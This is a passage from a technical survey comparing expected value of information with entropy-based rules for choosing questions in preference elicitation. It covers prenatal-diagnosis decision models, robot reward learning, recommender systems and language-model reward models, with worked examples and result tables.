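| 0.8 | 20% | 0.722 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.469 | 0.015 |

EIG is highest at the median of the belief because "yes" and "no" are equally likely there. But a "yes" at 0.5 raises the average only to 0.75, still below 0.8, so the system recommends the alternative either way. EVOI is highest at 0.8, where the two strategies tie. With a threshold of 0.7, one woman in ten falls between 0.7 and 0.8 and receives an outcome worth 0.75 on average instead of 0.8, so the average across all women is 0.005 lower than with a threshold of 0.8.

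Asking at 0.8 also raises the average result by as much as learning u exactly would, which is 0.02. There are only two strategies, and the choice between them depends only on which side of 0.8 the woman's u falls.

Changing the belief about u also moves only one of the two thresholds. If the system learned that most women give this outcome a low utility, the median would fall, but the strategies would still tie at 0.8. The belief does affect how much the question is worth, and so whether the system should ask about this outcome at all.

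An EIG system with two questions would do almost as well. After a "yes" at 0.5 it would ask at 0.75, and a second "yes" would raise the average to 0.875 and change the recommendation. Its expected gain would be 0.019, but it would have gained just as much by asking at 0.75 straight away, so the first question added nothing. In the prenatal model the waste could be much greater. As in the car-rental problem, if utilities are independent and answers are error-free, a median question about any outcome has the maximum EIG, so EIG doesn't show which outcome to ask about.

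The system can find a useful threshold even without a probability distribution. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier use worst-case regret, which requires only bounds on each utility. In the example, the safe alternative has the smallest worst-case regret, a loss of 0.2 if u turns out to be 1. As the threshold rises, the worst-case regret after a "yes" falls or stays the same, while the worst-case regret after a "no" rises or stays the same. One of their methods therefore picks the threshold at which the two are equal. Here that is 0.8 again, and either answer reduces the regret from 0.2 to 0. At 0.5, a "yes" would leave it at 0.2.

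This worst-case method sometimes stalls because every available question has at least one answer that brings no improvement. Wang and Boutilier also tried averaging the improvement over the two answers, but that method can get stuck at the edge of the range, where one answer would be very informative but can never occur. Weighting each answer by its probability, as EVOI does, worked considerably better than the other methods in their tests.

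### Wrong answers and related outcomes

Chajewska and colleagues' system treats every answer as correct, while Boutilier's simulations use a 3% error rate. If 3% of women answered wrongly in the example above, regardless of their true utility, the best threshold would still be 0.8. But the EVOI would fall by about half, from 0.02 to 0.0098, while the EIG would fall by less than a quarter, from 0.722 to 0.562 bits. Most of the loss in EVOI comes from women who should keep the safe alternative. The other outcome is worth only 0.4 to them on average, so a mistaken "yes" leaves them much worse off.

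Real mistakes probably reduce the EVOI less. Chajewska and colleagues note that people's answers are least reliable when s is close to their *indifference point*, the value at which they would find the certain outcome and the lottery equally good. Suppose that women whose utility is within 0.05 of the threshold answer at random and all others answer correctly. Then 5% of answers are wrong, more than before, but the EVOI falls only to 0.01875. The loss is small because, when the threshold is at the tie, the women most likely to answer wrongly are those for whom the two strategies are almost equally good.

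For most women, a threshold at a tie will also be some distance from their indifference point. The prenatal study reports an average distance of 0.21 over 20 questions and takes this as a sign that the questions would be easy to answer. Repeatedly asking about one outcome at the median makes the questions harder, because the thresholds get closer to the woman's indifference point on average. If the outcome's utility is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average distance is 0.25 for the first question, 0.125 for the second and 0.0625 for the third. Each question has an EIG of 1 bit only if the woman can answer it reliably. A response model that captured the growing difficulty would lower the EIG of the later questions and lead the system to ask about something else.

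Chajewska and colleagues suggest counting this difficulty against a question when calculating its value. They add that a second question in a row about the same outcome is easier than returning to an outcome from several questions ago, so the number of questions may understate the woman's effort when a system switches between outcomes to find the highest EVOI.

The assumption that utilities are independent is harder to defend. Chajewska and colleagues acknowledge that a woman's utility for one outcome involving a child with Down's syndrome is probably correlated with her utility for another. If the belief is a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions), the estimates of the other utilities change linearly with u, and the same argument works with different slopes. But each answer cuts off part of the bell curve, so the belief is no longer Gaussian. Chajewska and colleagues replace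 it with the closest Gaussian when they choose a question, but use the correct distribution when they decide whether to stop. A poor approximation may therefore lead to wasted questions, but it doesn't distort the estimate of regret used to decide when to stop.

The principle behind Proposition 1 still holds when the utilities are not independent. If moving the threshold slightly in either direction brings no improvement, the two strategies must be equally good for a woman whose utility is exactly at the threshold, given what else that utility implies about her. When utilities are correlated, the lines may become curves that cross several times, so the system has more candidate thresholds to compare and they are harder to find.

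### What the study found

Chajewska and colleagues tested their method on 51 utility functions that an earlier research project had elicited from pregnant women considering prenatal diagnosis. They divided the functions into five groups, learned the initial belief from four, tested the method on the fifth, and repeated this for each group (five-fold cross-validation). They ran the tests separately for each age, with two limits on expected regret. The ranges below show how the averages varied with age.

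| | Looser limit | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Fewest and most questions | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Average regret | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest regret | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The system asked few questions for a model with 108 outcomes. Its estimate of regret started high because the initial belief was broad. The estimate usually stayed above the actual regret, so the system tended to ask too many questions.

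Some recommendations were poor, which the averages don't show. A regret of 0.28 is as bad as exchanging a 28% chance of the best outcome for a 28% chance of the worst. The limit applies to the regret the system expects given its belief, so a woman whose preferences are unusual for the population can lose much more. The tighter limit reduced the largest regret to 0.087 but more than doubled the average number of questions.

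The sample also had too few utility functions to learn a complex belief, so the one used left out correlations. Because the method was tested on recorded utilities, the results don't show whether women would find its questions easy, or how well it would work if they made mistakes.

The study compared the new method with the earlier classification method, not with an entropy rule for the utility parameters. The new method asked far fewer questions on average. Its regret was similar with the looser limit and substantially lower with the tighter one.

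The earlier method does use entropy, but to measure uncertainty about which group the woman's utility function belongs to. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* begins with 55 complete utility functions and a simpler model with 22 outcomes. It puts two functions in the same group if the best strategy for one would cause little regret under the other. Of the 18 strategies the model allowed, only four were best for any of the 55 functions. The method then builds a tree of yes/no questions, choosing each one by how much it reduces the entropy of the group label. Identifying one of four groups takes at most 2 bits, however many bits it would take to describe the woman's utilities in full.

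Measuring entropy this way can lead to the same threshold as EVOI. In the example with the safe alternative, let the label be whichever strategy is better for the woman. A question at 0.8 removes all 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the label. A question at 0.5 removes only 0.24 bits, although it yields a full bit about u.

The woman's age shows the difference between the two kinds of entropy. Chajewska and colleagues assumed that utilities do not vary with age, so their system starts with the same distribution over utilities for a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old. A rule that minimised the entropy of that distribution would choose the same first question for both. The earlier method's trees do vary with age, because age changes the probabilities of the outcomes, and these affect which strategy is best. For teenagers, the most important question was about having a child with Down's syndrome after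 no test. The probability is so low at that age that only an extreme utility would justify doing anything, and the tree includes questions about this outcome at three thresholds. For 45-year-olds, the tree depends more on attitudes to abortion and miscarriage.

However, the entropy of a label doesn't depend on how harmful a wrong label would be. Telling two groups apart therefore counts as much when their best strategies are almost equally good for everyone as when the wrong strategy would be disastrous. The earlier method uses regret when forming the groups but not when choosing the questions.

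That may be one reason the newer method needed fewer questions, but the two methods also differ in other ways. The newer one starts from a probability distribution and stops once the expected regret is small enough, while the older one keeps dividing the utility functions until all the remaining ones have the same label. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from using EVOI. The car-rental study was closer to a direct test because it used random high-EIG questions as its baseline.

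## Teaching a robot: learning the weights or learning the behaviour

Robotics researchers have compared EIG with a rule based on the robot's resulting behaviour, using the same tasks and the same kind of simulated user. The options are *trajectories*, the possible sequences of a robot's states and actions, such as a car's path through traffic. A *reward function* gives each trajectory a number, usually a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other cars. The weights are the utility parameters.

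People find it hard to state weights or to guide a many-jointed arm through a demonstration. Instead, the robot can show two trajectories and ask which one the person prefers. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that each comparison carries only a little information, so it matters which pair the robot shows.

The usual response model makes mistakes more likely when the two trajectories are nearly as good as each other. If R is the person's reward function,

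$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

A person whose reward for A is 3 higher than for B picks A 95% of the time. If the difference is 0.2, they pick A 55% of the time.

### Why information gain replaced volume removal

EIG became the standard rule in this field by fixing a fault in an earlier rule, *volume removal*, which picks the question whose answer is expected to rule out as much of the belief as possible. For a comparison of two trajectories, volume removal's score reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever the robot considers both answers equally likely. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a robot can achieve this maximum by showing the same trajectory twice. The person's answer is then random, so the robot learns nothing. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually stopped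 at some other pair.

EIG is zero for the identical pair because it subtracts the uncertainty in the person's answer. For the same reason, it favours questions that people can answer confidently. Suppose a robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second are equally likely. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 would divide the range in half, but nobody could tell the two apart. In simulations and a user study, Bıyık and colleagues found that EIG produced easier questions than volume removal and learned the reward faster, with a similar amount of computation.

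They also proposed that the robot stop when no question's EIG exceeds its cost in bits.

Another practical advantage of EIG is that it can score any pair of trajectories, including randomly generated ones. So the robot doesn't need a *planner*, a program that finds the best trajectory for a given set of weights, until it has finished asking questions and has to act.

### Many weights, one best path

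Different weights can lead to the same behaviour. For example, doubling every weight leaves the ranking of all trajectories unchanged. But it also makes the person's answers more consistent under the response model, so learning the scale of the weights contributes to EIG unless the designer fixes that scale. Other changes alter the ranking but not which trajectory comes first.

Suppose a robot carries coffee across an office. The penalty for a path is its length in metres plus w for every second spent near people, where w is the number of extra metres the person would accept to avoid one such second.

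| Path | Length | Time near people | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 m | 4 s | below 1 |
| Middle | 12 m | 2 s | between 1 and 4 |
| Long | 20 m | 0 s | above 4 |

The long path is best for weights of 4.5 and 9.5, even though they are far apart. The best path changes between the much closer weights of 3.9 and 4.1, but taking the wrong one would be only about 1% worse.

In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) found the same pattern in a driving simulation. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors and compared each with a simulated user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values, even though the car could steer and accelerate continuously.

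They measured the two kinds of error as follows, where w is the estimate, w* is the user's true weight vector, and x_w is the best path under w:

$$\text{weight error} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{w \cdot w^*}{\|w\|\,\|w^*\|}\right), \qquad \text{path error} = \frac{c(x_w; w^*)}{c(x_{w^*}; w^*)} - 1$$

Weight error depends on the angle between the two vectors. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Path error is how much more the path the robot would take costs than the best path, by the user's standards. A path error of 0.15 means the path costs 15% more.

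### The maximum-regret rule

Wilde and colleagues argued that users judge a robot by its behaviour and have no interest in its weights. Their rule looks for two paths that would be costly to confuse:

1. Draw a set of weight vectors at random and find the best path for each.
2. For each pair of weight vectors, work out how much it would cost to follow the best path for one when the other was correct, and the reverse.
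3. Multiply the total by the current probability of each of the two weight vectors.
4. Show the person the two best paths for the highest-scoring pair.
5. Update the probabilities after the answer and return to step 2.

When the questions run out, the robot follows the path that is best for the average of the weights under its belief. The score for a pair of weight vectors w and w′ is

$$P(w)\,P(w')\left[\frac{c(x_w; w')}{c(x_{w'}; w')} + \frac{c(x_{w'}; w)}{c(x_w; w)}\right]$$

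Each fraction is a regret expressed as a ratio. In the office, suppose w is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If the robot took the direct path and w was 10, the cost would be 50 instead of 20, a ratio of 2.5. If it took the long path and w was 0, the cost would be 20 instead of 10, a ratio of 2. Together, the two paths therefore score 4.5 before multiplying by the probabilities, which are the same for every pair.

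This rule is a worst-case variant of EVOI. EVOI averages over everything the person might want and every answer they might give. Maximum regret uses only the single worst confusion, weighted by its probability, and leaves out what the robot would do after each answer. The two rules can choose different questions, as they do in the office if the person answers without error. The last row of the table compares two detours that are never the best path: 20 metres with 2 seconds near people, and 25 metres with 1 second.

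| Comparison | Answer changes at w = | EIG (bits) | Regret score | EVOI (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct or middle | 1 | 0.469 | 2.50 | 0.800 |
| Direct or long | 2.5 | 0.811 | 4.50 | 1.375 |
| Middle or long | 4 | 0.971 | 3.03 | 1.600 |
| Two detours | 5 | 1 | not considered | 1.500 |

Each rule chooses a different question. Maximum regret does worst of the three when the robot can ask only one question, but does as well as possible when it can ask two. The robot first asks the person to choose between the direct and long paths, then between the one they preferred and the middle path. It then knows the best path for certain, which saves 1.7 metres on average, as much as knowing w exactly. A robot that follows EIG asks about the detours and then splits the remaining range at 2.5 or 7.5. Neither second question can change its choice of path, so the average saving stays at 1.5 metres.

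### Three simulations

Wilde and colleagues compared their rule with the EIG rule from *Asking Easy Questions* on three tasks. In Driver, a car shares a three-lane road with another vehicle, and the reward has four features. Extended Driver adds more features, including acceleration and sideways movement. In Mobile, a robot crosses a building in which the user has marked 18 areas as desirable or undesirable for robot traffic. This task has 19 weights, one for each area and one for travel time.

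| | Driver | Extended Driver | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight error | Lower with EIG | Little progress with either rule | Equally poor with both |
| Path error with EIG | About equal overall | Median about 0.05 after 10 questions | Mean still about 0.15 after 8 questions |
| Path error with maximum regret | About equal overall | Mean and median near 0 after 8 questions | Near 0 in almost all trials after 5 questions |
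| Average chance of a correct answer, EIG | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Average chance of a correct answer, maximum regret | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

In Driver, EIG found weights closer to the user's, but the car drove no better overall. Maximum regret gave better paths from the second question to the eighth, and EIG gave slightly better ones for the last two. In the larger tasks, neither rule found the weights within ten questions. Maximum regret still found good paths, which is possible only because many weight vectors share a best path.

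In Mobile, the median path error with EIG also reached zero by the eighth question. The mean stayed high because some users still got much worse paths. Maximum regret had a few such cases too, which kept its mean at about 0.05 after five questions.

The difference doesn't seem to come from the trajectories available to each rule. In the driving tasks, the EIG rule chose from 500,000 random pairs, while maximum regret used the best paths for 200 weight vectors. Giving EIG the best paths as well didn't change the results. In Mobile, EIG did very poorly with random paths, so Wilde and colleagues gave both rules the same candidates.

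Maximum regret also produced questions that were at least as easy to answer, because two paths are usually easy to tell apart when choosing the wrong one would cause high regret. This happened even though its response model is cruder. The model assumes that users are right 85% of the time however similar the paths are, while the simulated users made more mistakes on similar pairs.

These are strong results for maximum regret, but they come only from simulated users with random weights, some of whom wanted the car to leave the road. Maximum regret also performed worse in the experiments for *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) than Wilde and colleagues had reported, probably because of differences in the reward model, environment or implementation.

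*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), by researchers behind both rules, uses them side by side and lets people say how strongly they prefer one trajectory over another. According to the paper, maximum regret takes less computation because it doesn't sum over the possible answers, but each trajectory it shows must be the best one for some user. Finding those trajectories requires a planner, which can be a serious obstacle. Even in the driving tasks, the planner sometimes returned poor paths, and Wilde and colleagues had to check its output against a stored list.

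### Which error predicts behaviour in a new situation

Someone who wants to use the learned reward elsewhere might still prefer accurate weights, since the true weights give the best path in every situation. Wilde and colleagues tested this by generating 200 estimates for each of 40 simulated users. They measured the errors in one driving scenario and the path errors in five others, where the second car started from a different position.

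| Correlation with path error in new scenarios | Driver | Extended Driver | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path error in the original scenario | 0.92 | 0.80 | none |
| Weight error | 0.28 | 0.27 | none |

Estimates with a weight error below about 0.01 gave the best path in every driving scenario. But ten questions rarely produce weights that accurate, and above that level, estimates with the same weight error could lead to either good or bad driving.

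Neither measure predicted anything in Mobile because its features are local. A journey between two points reveals nothing about areas the robot would never cross on the way, and those areas may matter for the next journey. Good behaviour on one task is therefore evidence of good behaviour on another only if both tasks depend on the same weights.

Behaviour can also be a poor measure of what a robot has learned. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied robots that learn from recorded data without further practice. In many standard tests, replacing every reward with zero or a constant produced behaviour at least as good as the true rewards did. Such tests cannot be used to tell good questions from bad ones. On tasks where the reward mattered, they found that choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed worked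 better than EIG.

### Scoring questions by agreement

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe three situations in which EIG selects the wrong questions. The first is the one Wilde and colleagues identified, where the goal is to find the best trajectory and many weights lead to it. In the second, the goal is to rank any two trajectories correctly. Some weights affect only a few trajectories, but EIG counts uncertainty about them as much as uncertainty about the others. In the third, the robot learns a reward in one domain, such as a simulator, and uses it in another, such as the real world, but EIG ignores which trajectories will be possible there.

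Maximum regret addresses only the first case, and it needs a planner. Ellis and colleagues instead let the designer choose a function f that measures how well two reward functions agree. They score a question by how well two weight vectors, drawn at random from the updated belief, are expected to agree:

$$\text{score}(q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\; E_{w,\,w' \sim P_r}\left[f(w, w')\right]$$

The robot doesn't know the true reward, so it can't measure agreement with it. The second draw, w′, stands in for the true reward, and each possible true reward counts in proportion to its probability. Further questions gain nothing when every pair of remaining weight vectors agrees, no matter how uncertain the weights are.

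In the office, let f be 1 if two values of w have the same best path and 0 otherwise. Before any question, two random draws of w agree 46% of the time. Comparing the middle and long paths raises this to 85%, while comparing the detours raises it to only 72%. Here the rule selects the same question as EVOI, although this version of f ignores how bad each disagreement would be.

Evaluating the score directly would mean drawing new samples for every possible answer to every candidate question. Ellis and colleagues avoid this by rewriting it in terms of the current belief:

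$$\text{score}(q) = \sum_{r} \frac{E_{w,\,w' \sim P}\left[R(r \mid q, w)\,R(r \mid q, w')\,f(w, w')\right]}{P(r \mid q)}$$

R is again the response model. A pair of weight vectors contributes more when both vectors make the answer likely, so one set of samples is enough for all the candidates.

EIG is the special case where f is the logarithm of the probability that the updated belief gives to w. The average is then minus the entropy of that belief, so the question with the highest EIG gets the highest score. This f is a log score for identifying the weights, and it doesn't depend on w′ or on what the robot will do with the weights.

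If f is instead minus the regret of following the best trajectory for w′ when w is true, the rule comes close to EVOI. It then picks the question that most improves the expected result for a robot that acts on a random draw from its belief, whereas EVOI assumes that the robot takes the best option under the whole belief. Computing this f would again require a planner, which the three measures that Ellis and colleagues tested don't need. One checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of comparisons, and another checks whether they rank a set of trajectories alike. The third, EPIC distance, is an existing measure designed to ignore differences that don't affect the best behaviour.

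They tested the rule on three transfers, with simulated users whose answers matched their true rewards about 95% of the time:

- In an artificial task with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the new domain.
- In a feeding task, the robot asked where to hold a spoon for a patient, using simulated trajectories of one make of robot arm. The learned reward was for another make.
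- In a writing task, the questions compared comments from a Reddit forum for veterinary advice, and the learned reward had to judge comments from a philosophy forum. The features included readability, tone and relevance.

The agreement rules beat EIG in all three, by up to 85%. In the artificial task, each version did best on its own measure. In the writing task, the version based on predicted answers eventually did better even on the ranking measure, perhaps because choosing one question at a time only approximates planning them all.

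Part of this advantage may come from extra information, because the first two measures use comparisons or trajectories typical of the new domain, which the EIG rule never sees. The tests also measured agreement between reward functions, not how well a robot performed when it acted on them. Ellis and colleagues chose this because a robot with the right reward function can still perform badly if it plans poorly. But the results don't show how much better a robot would bring the spoon to the patient's mouth.

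### Work on robots since 2025

These results date from 2024 or earlier. More recent studies suggest that the gap between learning the reward and learning the behaviour depends on how much of the reward the task uses.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) most clearly contrasts learning the reward with learning the behaviour, although its robot asks for demonstrations instead of comparisons. The robot picks a square on a grid, and an expert shows what to do from there. One rule for picking the square maximises information about the reward of each square. A second maximises information about whether the robot's current plan makes serious mistakes, and a third also weights each mistake by how often the plan visits the square where it occurs.

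On a grid with 100 squares and only two possible starting points, the third rule reached zero regret within 50 steps and clearly beat the first. The second did about as well as the first, so in this test the gain came from concentrating on the squares the robot would visit. On a smaller grid, where the robot could start anywhere and so could use information about almost every square, the rules based on reward and regret performed about equally well.

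All three rules use Shannon entropy but differ in what the entropy describes. In the earlier prenatal method, it described uncertainty about which group a woman belonged to. *Information Directed Reward Learning* had already taken a similar approach in 2021. Ellis and colleagues describe that method as seeking information about the differences between policies that might be optimal.

Another way to improve EIG is to correct the belief it starts from. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot that has already watched some demonstrations. People can't attend to everything at once, so a demonstrator may carefully avoid a laptop but ignore the distance to a person. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about the distance to the person, and sets the weights of irrelevant objects close to zero. EIG then favours comparisons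 that differ in the neglected feature.

In simulations, this improved the reward of the robot's chosen trajectories by 13.0% after five questions, compared with standard EIG, and by up to 30.8% in one setting. It also learned faster than a version that kept the flawed belief and sought information only about the neglected features. In a study with 12 people, correcting the belief helped, and so did telling people which feature to focus on. But in some simulations that advice eventually made results worse, because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the others.

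Two other papers deal with transfer. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, draw reward functions from the robot's belief and generate trajectories as if each were true. They also create new environments for the questions, and report that the learned rewards generalise well to other environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates transfer to how much errors in the reward change the best behaviour in the new setting. It still uses information gain to choose where to ask, but the measure gives weight to the errors that affect behaviour in that setting. This links information about the reward to better behaviour much more closely than plain EIG does.

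### Reward models for language models

Companies that train language models also learn reward functions from comparisons. They train a *reward model*, a network that scores responses, on pairs in which a person or another model has marked the better response. Most methods for choosing these pairs aim to make the reward model accurate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists Fisher information, the variance of the belief and EIG among the criteria used. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes recent work based on two criteria from classical experimental design. D-optimality reduces overall uncertainty about the parameters, much as EIG does, and G-optimality reduces the largest uncertainty in any prediction.

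Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested in *ActiveUltraFeedback* whether response pairs that produce a good reward model also produce a good language model. For each prompt, they generated responses from 30 language models, used different rules to select a pair, and had another model judge it. They then used each set of pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model directly. The table shows each model's benchmark improvement over the starting model.

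| How the rule selects a pair | Reward model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which is better (InfoMax) | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Two responses that might be the best (DTS) | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| Always one small and one large model (DeltaQwen) | +0.100 | +0.137 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 in the first column and 0.008 in the second as noise. By that standard, InfoMax was no better than random selection for the reward model and worse for the fine-tuned model. DeltaQwen gave the worst reward model in the table but the best fine-tuned model.

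InfoMax measures uncertainty but isn't Shannon EIG, so these results don't directly test the entropy rule. They don't favour simply looking for the best response either, since DTS did that and also did worse than random selection. Fine-tuning seems to work best with a clear contrast between a good response and a poor one. A rule for choosing pairs has to account for how the training method will use them.

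Choosing pairs carefully may not be worth the effort. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried a method that selects prompts by the entropy of the model's responses and then picks the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. The method had no consistent advantage over random selection on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some severe losses of general ability in one of the weaker models. The study tested only one selection method, and much larger models might behave differently.

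The most direct alternative is to judge a set of labels by the behaviour it produces. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) defines the best selection of rewards to label, within a fixed budget, as the one that produces the best-performing policy. A learner can test selections by training policies on them and measuring the results. Each trial takes a lot of resources, so the paper compares methods by the number of trials they need as well as by final performance.

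## Recommender systems and language-model assistants: what comparisons have found

A recommender chooses from a catalogue of films or articles much as a robot chooses from a set of trajectories. An assistant built on a language model may have to choose a purchase, a diagnosis or an answer. Researchers have tested rules for choosing questions on both, but in most studies the systems being compared also differed in other ways, such as how they decided when to stop asking.

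### EVOI against entropy in a recommender

Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested EVOI against two entropy-based rules on the same recommender in *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*. The recommender describes each item and each user by a list of numbers. The user's numbers are the utility parameters, and an item's predicted utility is again a weighted sum, with the user's numbers as the weights on the item's numbers.

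The recommender can show five items and ask the user to pick one. It can also ask about a *soft attribute*, a quality such as "funny" or "thought-provoking" that has no agreed definition. It uses tags that earlier users attached to items to estimate what each word means, then asks whether the user would prefer something funnier than the five items shown.

One entropy rule picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Like volume removal, it can favour questions that users would answer at random. The other rule, mutual information, is EIG for the numbers that describe the user's preferences, except that it ignores their overall scale.

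The main test used a simulated catalogue of 10,000 items and 16 simulated users, who each answered 20 questions. At each step the recommender generated 100 random questions and asked the one with the highest score. Biyik and colleagues measured how well the recommender's top five items matched the user's true top five, and how accurately it estimated the user's parameters. EVOI did best, and it gave better recommendations than either entropy rule at every stage. They show the size of the gap only in a chart.

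The comparison may have favored EVOI. Because a user may accept one of the displayed items at any time, half the weight in each question's score went to the expected quality of those items and half to EVOI or an entropy measure. Doubling every utility would leave this balance unchanged for EVOI, but information would count for less under the entropy rules, which measure it in bits. Biyik and colleagues had also chosen the even split in earlier tests that used only EVOI, so the entropy rules might have done better with a different weighting.

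The paper also describes the mutual-information rule as picking the question with the lowest score, which would be the least informative one. This is probably a slip, since the combined score increases with information.

How the recommender searched for a question also mattered. When it built its set of five items one at a time to maximise the EVOI-based score, it did worse overall than with random questions. Better search methods improved the recommendations by 10–15% over this method. Another test, with real film ratings, used only EVOI, so it did not compare the rules.

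### A near tie when every preference matters

Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, found much less difference between EIG and a rule that tries to reduce the system's final errors. At each step, a simulated reader chose the best of two or more papers from a catalogue of 13,108 physics papers. The system then had to predict which of two random papers the reader would prefer. The *misclassification error* is the probability that this prediction is wrong.

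The rival rule, the knowledge gradient, selects the question that is expected to leave the lowest misclassification error. This is EVOI when the system's only decision is its prediction, and a correct prediction is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

Pallone and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, asking the question with the highest EIG at each step is the best way to reduce entropy over any number of questions. The argument has three steps:

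1. They assume that the chance of a mistaken answer doesn't depend on how strongly the reader prefers one paper. The most information a question can provide is then fixed. In one of their settings, the reader answers at random 30% of the time, so a choice between two papers is correct 85% of the time and yields at most 1 − H(0.85) = 0.39 bits.
2. The information from a series of questions is the sum of what each adds to the ones before. Ten such questions can therefore yield at most 3.9 bits, however the system chooses them.
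3. If the system can always find a pair that splits its belief in half, EIG will choose one every time and reach that limit.

The last condition holds if the system can invent papers with any features. A real catalogue has gaps, so the best available pair may fall slightly short of meeting it. The first assumption also excludes the response model used for robots, in which people make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal.

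A second result connects entropy to the error rate. Let n be the number of papers in the test question, H(W) the entropy of the correct answer before the system asks anything, and I the number of bits it has learned about the reader's parameters. Then

$$\text{misclassification error} \ge \frac{H(W) - I - 1}{\log_2 n}$$

With eight equally likely papers, H(W) is 3 bits, and a system that has learned only 1 bit must be wrong at least a third of the time. So a system can't predict well without learning something about the parameters. But the bound doesn't imply that more information means fewer errors. The travel site that learned 2 bits about meals booked the wrong flight as often as before. With two papers, as in the tests that Pallone and colleagues ran, the right-hand side is never above zero, so the bound doesn't limit the error rate.

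In those simulations, each rule did better on its own measure, but the results were similar at every noise level tested. EIG took much less computation. With 15 candidate papers there are 105 possible pairs. EIG scores each pair once, while the knowledge gradient checks each pair against all 105 possible test questions. With the same amount of computation, EIG could consider 149 papers. Pallone and colleagues therefore recommend EIG, and think it would probably do better if both rules had the same amount of computation, though they didn't test this.

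The design of the task probably explains the near tie. A random test question can involve any two papers, so almost everything about the reader's taste matters, and every wrong prediction counts equally. In the soft-attribute study, the recommendations depended only on which five of the 10,000 items ranked highest.

Entropy was less reliable for deciding how many papers to show. If the reader answers at random 30% of the time, a choice among three papers can yield 0.66 bits of information, compared with 0.39 for two, so maximising EIG means showing more papers. But when answers were noisier or the system already knew a lot about the reader, choices between two papers reduced the error faster. Pallone and colleagues advise against using entropy to set the number of papers.

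### Estimating the scores with a language model

An assistant asked to "buy a T-shirt" starts without a list of utility parameters or a response model. It can use a language model to supply both. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, estimate EVOI as follows:

1. The system takes a list of hypotheses about what the user wants, and the model gives each one a probability.
2. The model writes several candidate questions with a fixed set of answers.
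3. For each question, the model predicts how a user would answer under each hypothesis. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities gives the chance of each answer.
4. The system adds a simulated answer to the conversation and asks the model for new probabilities. It repeats this for every possible answer.
5. It calculates each question's EVOI from these probabilities.
6. It asks the question with the highest EVOI if that exceeds the cost of asking. Otherwise it acts.

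Suppose there are three kinds of shirt. The right one is worth 1 to the user, and the others are worth nothing. The assistant considers asking, "Will you exercise in it?"

| What the user wants | Belief before | Chance of "yes" | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cotton shirt | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Sports shirt | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Designer shirt | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

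The chance of a "yes" is 0.36. After a "yes", the assistant would buy the sports shirt, with a 75% chance of being right, and after a "no" it would buy the cotton one, with a 70% chance. The EVOI is 0.36(0.75) + 0.64(0.70) − 0.50, or about 0.22. The EIG is calculated from the same simulated answers, which reduce the entropy from 1.49 bits to an average of 1.06, a gain of 0.42 bits. Once the model has produced the beliefs, both scores take little further computation when there are only a few possible actions.

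The last two columns follow Bayes' rule, but step 4 doesn't guarantee that. The new beliefs should average to the old one, but a model's confidence may rise whatever the answer. If the assistant asked an irrelevant question and the model raised the probability of the cotton shirt from 0.50 to 0.60 after every answer, the estimated EVOI would be 0.10, although the assistant would buy the same shirt. The estimated EIG would usually be too high as well. The system can avoid this error by calculating the new beliefs from the predicted answers in step 3, though those predictions may also be wrong.

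An example from Dong and colleagues suggests that their estimates of a question's value were sometimes much too high. Their agent had to identify one of 100 animals, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess. They list an estimated value of 0.26 for the first question, whether the animal is a mammal. Without questions, the agent was right only 1% of the time, and a yes/no answer can at most double that chance, so the true one-step value was about 0.01. Each question reduced the reward by 0.05, so with an accurate estimate the agent would have guessed immediately.

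### When to stop asking

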